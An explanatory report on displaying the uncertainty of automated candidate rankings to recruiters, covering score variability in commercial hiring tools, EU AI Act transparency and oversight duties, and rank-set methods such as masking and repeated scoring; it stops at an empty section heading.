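# Showing recruiters the uncertainty in automated candidate rankings: effects on trust and workload

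## What does a recruiter see when software ranks candidates?

Automated candidate ranking software compares each application with a job description, scores it and lists the applicants from highest score to lowest. A recruiter then reads from the top. Employers use such software mainly because applications arrive faster than people can read them. The list usually doesn't show how certain the ranking is. Some researchers have proposed displaying that uncertainty beside the ranking, hoping that recruiters would trust the ranking where it is reliable and check more carefully where it is not. It is still unclear whether recruiters would do so and how much work it would add.

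### From job description to shortlist

Suppose a company advertises for a data analyst, and the hiring manager wants someone who writes good SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and preferably has some experience in healthcare. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a preprint review of recruitment software, describes the steps that follow. The software turns the request into structured requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, removes those who fail explicit filters and ranks the rest. Along the way, it parses each CV, extracting job titles, dates and skills into fields that a program can compare.

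Candidates can drop out at every step. The manager's mild preference for healthcare may become a requirement without anyone noticing. A scanning error or a rare job title may keep a qualified person out of the pool, and, as Zhao and Wei point out, even a perfect ranking would not then include that person.

*Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial hiring platform where a model predicts one number for each candidate, the point score. The platform ranks candidates by score, and the recruiter sees the top *k* names, the shortlist. For their tests, Nair and colleagues assume a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter who looks at 50. Interviews come afterwards. At the firm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), where human recruiters do the first screening themselves, a candidate who passes has an initial interview, then a visit with further interviews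 by likely colleagues. The hiring team then meets to grade everyone on a fixed rubric.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben apply for the analyst job, and each one's score is the average of two parts, SQL and healthcare experience. Ana has 90 and 72, so she scores 81 and appears first. Ben has 76 and 84, so he scores 80 and appears second. If someone changes the weights from 50:50 to 45:55 in favour of healthcare, Ana falls to 80.1, Ben rises to 80.4, and they change places. Recruiters routinely make such adjustments. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* lists setting the weight of each requirement, which alters the candidates' scores, among the jobs of the recruiting team at Huntress, a cybersecurity company.

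The wording of a CV can have the same effect as a change of weights. Suppose that each score would typically move by three points if the applicant had described the same experience in other words, and that these movements are independent and follow a bell curve. The typical error in the gap between two scores is then 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If Ana scores one point more than Ben, the chance that she truly belongs above him is about 59 per cent. If she scores ten points more, it is about 99 per cent. A recruiter who sees only the order cannot distinguish these cases. A recruiter who sees the scores can tell that 81 and 80 are close, but not whether a one-point difference is meaningful.

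A one-point gap at the top of the list does little harm, since the recruiter will probably open both CVs. If the cut-off falls between 50th and 51st place, the same gap decides whether anyone opens the 51st application. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (*Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, 2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in 2020. One participant, whose company scored applicants with an online assessment, set the threshold based on the number of assessments received and the spread of scores, to keep the productivity gain. Another said that staff rarely reviewed the bottom tier. A consultant with a background in organisational psychology objected to hard cut-offs and wanted the scores treated as supplementary information. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but they show that a cut-off can depend on the number of applicants as well as their quality.

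### What the score leaves out

Noise in the score is one of the *algorithmic unknowns*, the things about a candidate that a screening system has no sound basis for judging. Three others have different causes, and a recruiter would have to handle each one differently.

Information may be missing from the CV. If Ben has used SQL for years but mentions it only once, in passing, a program that treats missing information as a "no" will rank him below a weaker applicant who listed the skill. Zhao and Wei argue that missing evidence should stay "unknown" and never become a negative fact. Their example is permission to work in the country, which many CVs do not mention. Missing information makes the work harder for people too. In interviews for *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), recruiters said that time gaps and thin detail made filtering harder and more prone to bias. In principle, the missing information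 is easy to get, because someone can ask the applicant for it.

Even a complete CV doesn't help if the candidate is unlike the people in the model's training data. A former nurse who taught herself SQL may be an excellent healthcare analyst, but the scores of a model trained mostly on statistics graduates are little guide to that. Nair and colleagues cite non-traditional backgrounds, institutional prestige and how people mention their expertise as reasons why scores are noisy estimates of fit. In the study by Li and colleagues, one recruiter "liked" several profiles from Google, and his search tool then showed him only Google employees. Another recruiter had often hired people who were a "75%, 80% fit" on paper and did well in the job, and she avoided the automatic matches because she feared missing such people. Both recruiters were using software that searches for potential candidates, so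 their experience applies to the ranking of applicants only by analogy.

The hardest thing to know is who the right hire was, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and sees the performance of those it hired only months later. Recruiters' opinions don't settle the question either. Zhao and Wei note that recruiters disagree with one another and may carry old inequities into their judgments. IT Brew describes a six-month trial in which the consultancy West Monroe compared an AI sourcing tool with its own manual selection. The tool left out candidates whom human reviewers preferred, and the firm then worked with the vendor to adjust the algorithm to its standards. The adjustment brought the tool closer to the reviewers' judgments but did not show that those judgments were right.

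Uncertainty displays in hiring are hard to check. *Model calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather service can check its calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which it forecast a 70 per cent chance. Nair and colleagues concede that screening decisions can't be checked this way, because their true outcomes are unknown. Their prototype shows rank sets, which list the ranks a candidate could take and the probability of each, but those probabilities describe how stable the scores are. Likewise, Ana's 59 per cent is the chance that she would still outscore Ben without the noise. If the score measures the wrong thing, she could outscore him reliably and still be the worse analyst.

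### Volume, time and confidence

Most current figures on recruiters' working conditions come from companies that sell hiring software, and they describe those companies' customers. The average opening drew about 242 applications in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2017, according to IT Brew, citing data from the vendor Greenhouse. Employ, another vendor, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before (HR Dive, 2026). A third vendor, iCIMS (2026), reports an average of only 31 applicants per open role. The three firms have different customers, so none of these figures represents the whole labour market.

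Applicant numbers also vary widely around the average. Joveo (2026), a seller of recruitment advertising, found that applicant numbers grew up to ninefold in certain occupations between November 2022 and November 2025, with no meaningful increase for jobs that require a licence and a fixed location. Huntress receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role.

Few of these applications get far. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which draws on 161.8 million US applications from January to August 2026, counts 75 of every 1,000 as screened, 32 as reaching a first interview and 5 as ending in a hire. It puts the number of applications per hire at 194 overall and at 474 among its smallest customers. (A figure per hire is not a figure per vacancy: a third of the openings closed with nobody hired.)

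Estimates of how long recruiters spend on each CV range from seconds to minutes. When the job site TheLadders began its eye-tracking research, the accepted figure came from recruiters themselves, who reported as much as four to five minutes, according to TheLadders' *Keeping an Eye on Recruiter Behavior* (2012). The World Economic Forum's *What recruiters look for on your CV* (2014) repeats the eye-tracking result, an average of six seconds before the first decision in a sample of 30 recruiters. More recent figures are longer but still under a minute. A recruiter in *Finding the Magic Sauce* estimated 12 to 20 seconds, and *Hiring as Exploration* cites a median of 31 seconds from work by Lerner (2024).

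At 31 seconds per CV, a recruiter needs about two hours to read 242 CVs, about 17 hours to read 2,000, and 26 minutes to read a shortlist of 50. If an uncertainty display added ten seconds per CV, the shortlist would take a third longer. Without a software ranking, recruiters still don't read every CV carefully. Joveo says that in occupations flooded with applicants, recruiters often hired from the first wave and never reached better applicants further down the queue. Joveo's announcement does not include how it identified the better applicants, but a queue in order of arrival also ranks candidates, without any attempt to measure their suitability.

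In *An AI Trust Crisis*, a survey that the hiring software vendor Greenhouse published in November 2025, only 21 per cent of US recruiters were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates, and 8 per cent had no idea what their algorithms prioritised. Half said that AI had improved hiring overall. Hiring managers, who receive the shortlist and seldom see the other applications, were more positive, with 70 per cent saying that AI helped them make faster and better decisions.

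These percentages come from a small sample. Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) lists 219 US recruiters, so 21 per cent would be about 46 people. Its sample sizes match those of the November release, which suggests that both describe the same survey and that the report is not independent confirmation. Some of the percentages may also be based on only part of the sample. The release says that a quarter of recruiters were not confident in their AI systems at all. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, a news article on the survey, instead says that a quarter were "not very confident" or "not confident at all", apparently among the 53 per cent whose software carries out the screening checks. The survey is good evidence that some recruiters are uneasy, but weak evidence of how many.

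### Trust, reliance and effort

In the study of such systems, *trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the system, and *reliance* is what the person does with its output. The two can differ, so a recruiter with 242 applications and one free afternoon may follow a list that she does not trust at all. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) describes recruiters who use AI screening as a first filter because they have more applications than they can read, even though they can see little of why certain CVs surface.

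*Overreliance* means following wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice. A common cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches what the system deserves in each case. It differs from model calibration, which concerns the system's own stated confidence. By this standard, we can't say whether the 21 per cent in Greenhouse's survey is too low or too high, because nobody knows how many qualified people the systems reject. The systems may deserve low confidence.

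A made-up example shows why increasing recruiters' trust in rankings is the wrong goal. Suppose a recruiter has to choose the better candidate in each of 100 pairs, and that right answers exist, despite the difficulty above. In 50 pairs the scores are far apart and the ranking is right 90 per cent of the time. In the other 50 the scores are as close as Ana's and Ben's, and the ranking is right half the time. The recruiter's own reading of the CVs is right 66 per cent of the time in both groups. If she always follows the ranking, she gets 70 pairs right, and if she always ignores it, she gets 66. If she follows it when the gap is wide and reads the CVs when it is narrow, she gets 78. Persuading her to trust the ranking on every pair would leave her with eight fewer right decisions than this mixed approach.

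She gets the better result by reading 100 CVs that the recruiter who always follows the list can skip. This reading adds to her *cognitive load*, the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure cognitive load by asking people about it, by timing them or by testing how well they perform a second task at the same time. A display can add load because people have to work out what a probability or a chart means and do the additional reading that the display prompts. Only the reading can improve a decision directly, so total time or effort is hard to interpret without knowing how much went to each. The extra reading improves her result only if 31 seconds with a CV lets her do better than a coin toss in the close cases.

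Applicants' trust is separate from recruiters' trust. In the Greenhouse survey, 46 per cent of US job seekers said that their trust in hiring had fallen over the past year, and only 8 per cent believed that AI made hiring fairer. Applicants do not see the recruiter's screen, and they care about whether the process treats them fairly. Showing uncertainty could help recruiters use the ranking more discerningly without making applicants any less suspicious. From here on, "trust" means the recruiter's trust unless otherwise stated.

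Suppose the screen marks Ana and Ben as too close to separate. The recruiter might treat them as tied and invite both, which would improve her reliance on the ranking with almost no extra effort. She might study the mark, find it puzzling and pick Ana anyway, in which case the mark would only add effort. She might go back to both CVs and find Ben's healthcare work, so that the mark would improve her reliance but also add effort. Or she might never look at the mark. To tell these outcomes apart, a study has to record recruiters' decisions and effort together, on cases where the experimenter has a defensible standard for the right answer. Nair and colleagues expected their design to raise cognitive load, and left it to future user studies to find out whether it would also foster trust.

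## What do hiring tools disclose about their limits, and what must they disclose?

Marking Ana and Ben as too close to separate would require some estimate of how far their scores can move. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, collected evidence of that kind on two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, by repeatedly sending them the same CVs. It published the results in *Humanless Resources?* on 9 July 2026.

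### Identical CVs, different scores

In January and February 2026, the testers signed up for free trials as an employer hiring for two roles, legal officer and technologist. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that they created ten identical listings for each role, using job descriptions from the group's own past vacancies. Two staff members acted as applicants. Each wrote a bare CV of education and work experience, then had ChatGPT write a second from the job advert and a list of previous jobs, making four CVs in all. The testers submitted ten copies of a CV, one to each of the ten identical listings, so any difference in score between copies had to come from the software.

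| Platform | Role | Who wrote the CV | Scores for identical applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talenteria | Legal officer | Applicant | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist | Applicant | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Legal officer | ChatGPT | Up to 0.44 points apart |
| Talenteria | Technologist | ChatGPT | 4.4 to 4.57 out of 10 |
| Manatal | Technologist | Applicant | 28% for eight of the ten, other values for two |
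| Manatal | Technologist | ChatGPT | Both 55% and 78% |

Talenteria's scores for ten copies of the applicant's own legal officer CV spanned 1.73 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies that a score typically moves by a little under 0.6 points. By the same arithmetic as for Ana and Ben, a candidate who scores half a point more than another would truly belong above them about 74 per cent of the time, and one who scores a full point more about 90 per cent of the time. Ten scores are too few for a firm estimate, and some of Talenteria's scores repeated exactly, which a bell curve would not produce. Still, a recruiter who treats 6.8 and 6.3 as clearly different is reading too much into the gap.

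These differences in score matter most at a cut-off. Talenteria let employers automatically reject applicants who scored below a chosen number, and Privacy International set it at 6. Two of the ten copies of the legal officer CV had scored below that. When the testers applied again with the rule switched on, the filter also applied it inconsistently. It left unsorted two legal officer applications that scored below 6 and one that scored 7, and it rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Because the testers chose the cut-off, the experiment shows that the same CV can score both above and below a cut-off, but not how often this happens in real hiring.

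Stable scores were not necessarily better. The narrowest range in the table is Talenteria's for the technologist CV that ChatGPT wrote, which had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a degree. Talenteria scored it well above the technologist's own CV every time. A display based on repeated scoring would have marked this score as one of the most certain on the list. On Manatal, where the same CV's score varied by 23 percentage points, the display would have flagged it as uncertain, but only by luck, since the variation had no evident connection with the missing degree.

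In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI evaluation of CVs "may involve some variability" and added that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It said that a CV tailored to the advert can score higher because it contains more matching terms, and that the platform does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs. The company also objected that the tests took place months earlier in a free trial, on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, and that it has since moved to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring logic. Manatal did not reply. The figures therefore describe two products at one point in time, and scores from the current versions may vary less. No recruiters took part, so the figures don't show how recruiters would have reacted to the variation.

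### What appears beside the score

Both platforms gave a written summary with the score. In one summary for the technologist role, Manatal gave the candidate a 23 per cent match and said they met two required criteria but lacked experience in areas such as system administration and project management. A recruiter can't tell from this whether the candidate has never done such work or left it out of a short CV. Zhao and Wei warned against treating missing evidence as a negative fact in this way. The wording of the summaries also varied between identical applications.

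Privacy International found no explanation of how the software turned a CV into a number. One Talenteria summary gave a legal officer 7 out of 10 but described little depth in human rights and under three years of relevant experience, when a higher score required seven. When the testers added a requirement on Manatal for proficiency in one of the six official UN languages, a legal officer's match rose from 60 to 70 per cent, although the officer's CV listed no language qualification. The summaries give recruiters some reasons for a score but no way to judge whether another run would produce a different one.

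Other vendors' advertising gives a similar impression. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) examined dashboards that HR software companies present on their websites as AI products. Most of the dashboards carried no notice that AI had generated the results, and metrics such as the risk of an employee leaving came without explanation. In one ranking of applicants, the candidate in first place had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below. The dashboard did not explain the order, though there may have been a good reason for it. These observations are weak evidence of how often live products omit such information, because promotional images can leave out features that paying customers see and the paper reproduces only three examples.

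Vendors may also explain a tool's limits in manuals and training. Talenteria told Privacy International that its knockout questions, which disqualify applicants who answer them wrongly, suit strict requirements such as a work permit or licence. The set-up page in the trial did not include that advice, but the company said that customers who use the feature typically receive guidance and can consult the documentation. It also listed improvements, including clearer explanations of scoring criteria and a way for recruiters to replace the AI's score with their own, which the trial version lacked. Replacing scores helps only when a recruiter has some reason to suspect one is wrong, and the company did not mention showing recruiters how much a score varies.

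### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". In its examples, the European Commission includes a tool that scores and ranks candidates, even if recruiters may override it, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. A program that only organises CV information into a searchable database falls under an exception. The Commission's classification guidelines are a draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, and the Commission may update the examples.

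The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it at work. For hiring software these are usually the vendor and the employer. Under the European Commission's text of Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It must also supply instructions for use that state:

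- the system's level of accuracy and robustness, with the metrics, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and information about its training data;
- where applicable, what it can provide to help explain an output, and how to interpret that output.

Variation in how a tool rates identical CVs seems to belong under robustness. Accuracy is harder to measure without data on true outcomes, so a vendor could instead measure agreement with recruiters' past choices. Article 13 requires the vendor to state its accuracy metric but does not prescribe one.

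Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 requires employers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources for oversight. An employer could perhaps comply while giving a well-trained recruiter only half a minute per CV, though "necessary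 support" arguably includes enough time to do the job.

### In the manual or on the screen?

None of these three articles mentions uncertainty about an individual result. The explicit duty to state accuracy applies to the instructions for use, where accuracy describes the system as a whole. In the made-up example of 100 pairs, a manual could truthfully give an accuracy of 70 per cent, but the recruiter still would not know whether the ranking of two particular candidates was reliable or no better than a coin toss.

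There is a reasonable legal argument that disclosing a tool's limits in a manual isn't enough. Article 14 covers the interface and requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees a score of 5.5 without knowing that the same CV might have scored 7.23 arguably can't do so. A general warning about automation bias also doesn't help much in deciding which of 50 candidates to check.

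However, Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and it mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account. Article 13 details what the instructions must contain but has no comparable list for individual results. On the wording alone, the more natural reading is that a provider could comply with good documentation, training and a working override, and that a display for each candidate is one permissible way to support oversight. A provider that did show rank sets would have to explain them in the instructions, because Article 13 covers technical measures that help people interpret outputs.

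This reading could change, because the amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on how Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 apply, which could define correct interpretation for a ranked list. That definition would affect recruiters' workload as well as their trust, since they read a manual at most once, while a mark beside every name takes some attention each time they open a shortlist.

### When the duties begin

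These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses. The law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same new date.

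Products already on the market may have longer to comply. According to the compliance website SAIG, high-risk systems in service before the date are generally exempt from the immediate obligation unless they are substantially modified. This exception could be hard to apply to software that changes often. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or scoring logic, and someone would have to decide which updates were substantial.

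Providers and deployers must already take measures to support *AI literacy*, the knowledge that staff need to work with AI systems, taking into account the staff's training and the people affected. The omnibus rewrote this duty and made clear that no one has to guarantee a particular level of literacy. An employer could use the training to teach recruiters that scores vary in general, but this would not warn them about a particular candidate's score.

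### Information for applicants

Other rules now in force mainly inform or protect the applicant. Privacy International points to data protection law in the EU and the UK, which gives people rights to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and limits significant decisions based on automated processing alone. In guidance that the group quotes, the UK regulator says that whether a system makes decisions or merely supports them depends largely on the degree and quality of human review. An employer may therefore find it harder to maintain that a person made the decision if the recruiter approved the list without examining it. If the recruiter's screen does not show how the tool produced a score, she also has little to tell an applicant who asks.

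Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of the hiring tools it covers and notice to candidates that an employer is using one. A bias audit, they explain, concerns how errors fall across groups, not how many there are overall. A recruiter can't learn from either the notice or the audit how reliable the ranking is, for instance between the candidates in 50th and 51st place. A tool that assigned scores at random would favour no group on average, so it could do well in a comparison between groups even though its ranking was meaningless.

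Job seekers seem to value a human decision-maker more than a bias audit. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 U.S. job seekers to choose from pairs of imaginary hiring systems. An independent bias audit raised the probability that they chose a system by about 7 percentage points, and having a human make the final decision raised it by about 27. The participants did not learn how closely that person would examine the AI's output.

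## How is uncertainty in a candidate's rank calculated?

The person making the final decision can examine close calls more carefully only if the software identifies them. The prototype by Nair and colleagues does this by repeatedly removing random parts of each candidate's profile and recording how far the candidate moves in the ranking. The method doesn't need access to the scoring model's inner workings, so it also works on a *black box*, a model that outsiders can run but not inspect.

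### Masking, rescoring and counting

The software represents each candidate as a list of features, which might include skills, job titles and years of experience. It hides a random selection of these features, a step called *masking*, and scores the candidate on the rest. It repeats this with different selections until each candidate has a collection of scores instead of a single one. LIME, a well-known technique for explaining a model's output, similarly makes small changes to the input and measures how the output changes.

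Suppose five rounds of masking give Ana scores of 81, 79, 79, 77 and 74, and Ben scores of 80, 78, 76, 75 and 55. Ben's 55 comes from the round that hid the only line where he mentions SQL. The software picks one of Ana's scores and one of Ben's at random and records who is ahead. Ana is ahead in 17 of the 25 equally likely pairs, so she has a 0.68 probability of ranking first and a 0.32 probability of ranking second. These two probabilities make up her rank set.

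With 1,000 candidates there are too many combinations to list, so the software samples them, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. It draws one score for every candidate, ranks the candidates by score, records each one's place, and then repeats the process. If a candidate comes 12th in 30 of 1,000 draws, their probability of being 12th is 0.03. Nair and colleagues ignored probabilities below 0.01 in their experiments.

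This threshold could hide the most uncertain candidates. A candidate equally likely to hold any of 200 ranks has a probability of only 0.005 for each, so the threshold removes every one of those ranks. Nair and colleagues do not say whether they applied the threshold before or after summarising the rank sets, how many features they masked, or how many draws they made. Masking more features would normally make the scores vary more, so the uncertainty a recruiter sees depends partly on a setting the developers chose.

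### Expected rank, variance and entropy

A rank set can contain dozens of probabilities, too many to read for each of 50 candidates, so Nair and colleagues reduce each set to three numbers. The table shows these numbers for an invented pool of three candidates.

| Candidate | Probability of 1st | Probability of 2nd | Probability of 3rd | Expected rank | Rank variance | Rank entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
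| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Write *p<sub>ij</sub>* for the probability that candidate *i* takes rank *j*. The three measures are then:

- *Expected rank*, Σ<sub>j</sub> *j p<sub>ij</sub>*, is the average of the possible ranks, weighted by their probabilities. For A it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4.
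- *Rank variance*, Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>ij</sub>* (*j* − expected rank)², is the average squared distance from the expected rank.
- *Rank entropy*, −Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>ij</sub>* log *p<sub>ij</sub>*, is zero if the candidate always takes the same rank and highest if all ranks are equally likely. With three ranks and natural logarithms, the highest possible value is 1.10.

(Nair and colleagues print the entropy formula without the minus sign and sum over candidates instead of ranks, presumably by mistake. The version above is the standard one.)

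Candidates A and C have the same variance but different entropies. A usually comes first but occasionally drops to third, while C's probability is split more evenly, mostly between second and third. Variance depends on how far apart the possible ranks are, whereas entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread across them.

In a large pool, the two measures can give very different results. Suppose Carla is equally likely to come 1st or 1,000th, and Dan is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 10th. Carla's entropy is 0.69 and Dan's is 2.30, so a list sorted by entropy would show Dan as more uncertain. But the recruiter should check Carla's CV, because she has only an even chance of making a shortlist of 50, while Dan is certain to make it.

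Expected rank is no better for Carla. Hers is 500.5, far behind a candidate who always comes 60th, although she belongs at the top half the time and the other candidate never belongs in the top 50. The probability of a place in the top *k* would be more useful to a recruiter with a shortlist. It is the sum of the first *k* probabilities in the rank set. For a shortlist of two from the table, this probability is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C.

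Nair and colleagues also tried to find the single most likely order of all the candidates using *linear programming*, which finds the best solution under a set of constraints. This gave them little information when rank variance was high.

### Sixteen vacancies

Nair and colleagues tested the method on real job specifications and anonymised candidate profiles from the hiring platform. For each of 16 vacancies, they compared the ordinary ranking with the one based on uncertainty. Their main measure was *Jaccard similarity*, the number of candidates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.000 to 0.695.

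If two shortlists of 50 share *m* names, their Jaccard similarity is *m* / (100 − *m*). The value of 0.136 for a ReactJS developer therefore means that the shortlists shared 12 names (12/88 ≈ 0.136). This assumes that Nair and colleagues compared whole shortlists, which they don't state outright, but all 16 of their values match fractions of this form.

| Vacancy | Jaccard similarity | Shared names out of 50 | Rank-biased overlap | Mean entropy |
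|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical warehouse associate | 0.695 | 41 | 0.714 | 2.889 |
| Office administrator | 0.316 | 24 | 0.163 | 3.474 |
| Data engineer (one vacancy) | 0.176 | 15 | 0.242 | 3.152 |
| ReactJS developer | 0.136 | 12 | 0.224 | 3.496 |
| Data engineer (another vacancy) | 0.042 | 4 | 0.051 | 3.214 |
| Sales executive | 0.010 | 1 | 0.002 | 3.177 |
| Business development and sponsorships manager | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 3.089 |

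*Rank-biased overlap* also depends on order. At each place in the two lists, it calculates the share of names they have in common so far, then averages these shares, giving more weight to the top places. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no names in common score 0.

Only the warehouse vacancy kept more than half of its shortlist, and the median across all 16 was 13 shared names. Two shortlists picked at random from 1,000 people would share 2.5 names on average, so for the sales executive and the business development manager the two rankings agreed no better than chance. Nair and colleagues add that most candidates' ranks overlapped too much to tell them apart, and that the top performers formed clusters. They conclude that employers should be cautious about using AI models for hiring.

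The results show that a recruiter who switched to the new ranking would see very different people, but random noise alone can't explain the difference. If masking added the same kind of noise to everyone's score, centred on the original score, then with enough draws the order by expected rank would match the order by point score, and the shortlists would share all 50 names. Masking must therefore have lowered some scores more than others or made some more variable than others.

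The entropy figures also suggest that noise wasn't the only reason the shortlists differed. If uncertainty about everyone's rank were the cause, the shortlists should share fewer names in vacancies with higher mean entropy. The correlation across the 16 vacancies is about −0.07, practically zero, although 16 vacancies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### What masking measures

Masking measures how much a candidate's score depends on particular parts of the profile. Ben's 55 shows that his place depends on a single line about SQL, which a recruiter could ask him about. It does not show that he is worse at SQL than Ana, who may just have mentioned it in five places. Hiding one of those five mentions hardly affects her score, so ranking by expected rank favours applicants who repeat themselves.

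A profile with random gaps may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Its low score might then reflect the gaps more than the candidate. Since the gaps affect some people more than others, the procedure meant to measure uncertainty in the ranking can change the ranking.

Masking doesn't detect some algorithmic unknowns. It can only remove information, so it can't reveal the experience Ben left out of his CV. If the model undervalues the former nurse who taught herself SQL, it will probably undervalue every masked version of her profile too. She would then have a low expected rank and low entropy, and the recruiter would see a confident judgement that she is unsuitable.

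Nair and colleagues also tested the method on simulated candidates whose true ranking they had set. In each of 30 trials, they drew noisy scores from a bell curve centred on each candidate's true score. They then used rank-biased overlap to compare the rankings with the true one. As the noise grew, rankings based on a single noisy score moved further from the true ranking, while those based on each candidate's average rank stayed considerably closer to it.

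The test's design made this result almost inevitable, because independent errors centred on the true value tend to cancel out when averaged. For instance, if Ana is truly one point better than Ben, averaging 25 independent readings of each, with the same three-point error as before, raises the chance that she comes first from 59 to about 88 per cent.

With real applicants, the software has only one CV from Ben, and every masked version is based on it, so the scores it averages are not independent. If his wording lowers his score by three points, it will lower it by roughly the same amount in most of those versions, and the error will remain in the average. A real vacancy also has no true ranking that could show which of the two ReactJS shortlists was better. No recruiters chose candidates from either shortlist, so these results don't show whether the new ranking would lead to better decisions.

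### Scoring the same facts again

A simpler method is to leave the CV unchanged and score it several times, as Privacy International did with its ten identical applications. Any variation then comes from the model alone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, found that reliability "varied dramatically" between models. For the version it labels ChatGPT-fast, ratings had a mean of 91.8 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 1.5 for a finance job, and a mean of 65.8 and a standard deviation of 2.7 for a fraud job. Using the same calculation as for Ana and Ben, the typical error in the gap between two scores would be 2.1 points for the finance job and 3.8 for the fraud job. The same gap could therefore be meaningful for one vacancy but not for another, even with the same software.

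A vendor could configure a model to return the same score every time, which would reduce the uncertainty measured by repeated scoring to zero without making the score more accurate. A vendor could instead use an *ensemble*, a group of models that score each CV separately, and show the recruiter where they disagree. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) cites a preprint on automated scoring of job interviews that reported differences in both consistency on repeat scoring and agreement between models. Its findings apply to CVs only by analogy. Models trained on similar data may also all undervalue the former nurse in the same way, and the ensemble would then show high agreement on a wrong score.

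Rewriting a CV without changing its facts gives a better idea of how much the wording matters. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates at three levels of competence across 17 occupations. They presented each candidate's CV in five forms:

- the original bullet points;
- a wordier version;
- continuous prose;
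- text polished in the style of AI writing;
- text with the kinds of error that document conversion introduces.

An automatic check rejected five of the 510 versions because they failed to preserve the facts. Several small language models then scored each CV separately. In pairs where one candidate was stronger by design, the most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave that candidate the higher score 78.1 per cent of the time, but a change of presentation altered 29.6 per cent of its pairwise decisions. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4 and 41.4 per cent.

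Chen and Xiao point out that a changed decision may correct an earlier mistake. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally competent, so neither order is wrong. The models are almost certainly far smaller than the GPT-5 models that Talenteria says it now uses, so commercial products may be more stable.

As with Talenteria's steady scores for the CV that lacked a degree, stability was no sign of accuracy. BM25, a traditional formula for matching keywords, changed only 4 per cent of its decisions but gave the stronger candidate the higher score in just 48.8 per cent of pairs. (The rewritten CVs kept many of the keywords, which helped BM25 to remain stable.)

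Some software uses a language model to compare candidates with each other instead of scoring them one by one. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles and found that the order of a pair of résumés significantly affected which one the model chose. Such software could shuffle the candidates, repeat the comparison and count how often each candidate gets each rank. This would produce rank sets without masking anything, though again they would measure only how stable the model's choices are.

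A ranking can also depend on the weights the recruiter chose. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a hiring committee that ranks candidates by a weighted sum of aptitude and experience. An existing measure, *exact stability*, is the share of all possible weightings that produce a given ranking. In the first section's example, Ana leads Ben whenever SQL has more than about 46 per cent of the weight, so the exact stability of her lead is 54 per cent. The paper proposes a broader measure, *general stability*, which also takes into account weightings that produce a similar ranking.

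Masking and repeated scoring keep the weights fixed, so they don't measure uncertainty about what the weights should be. The recruiter can resolve that uncertainty by asking the hiring manager how much healthcare experience matters, without reading another CV.

### Sets with a guarantee

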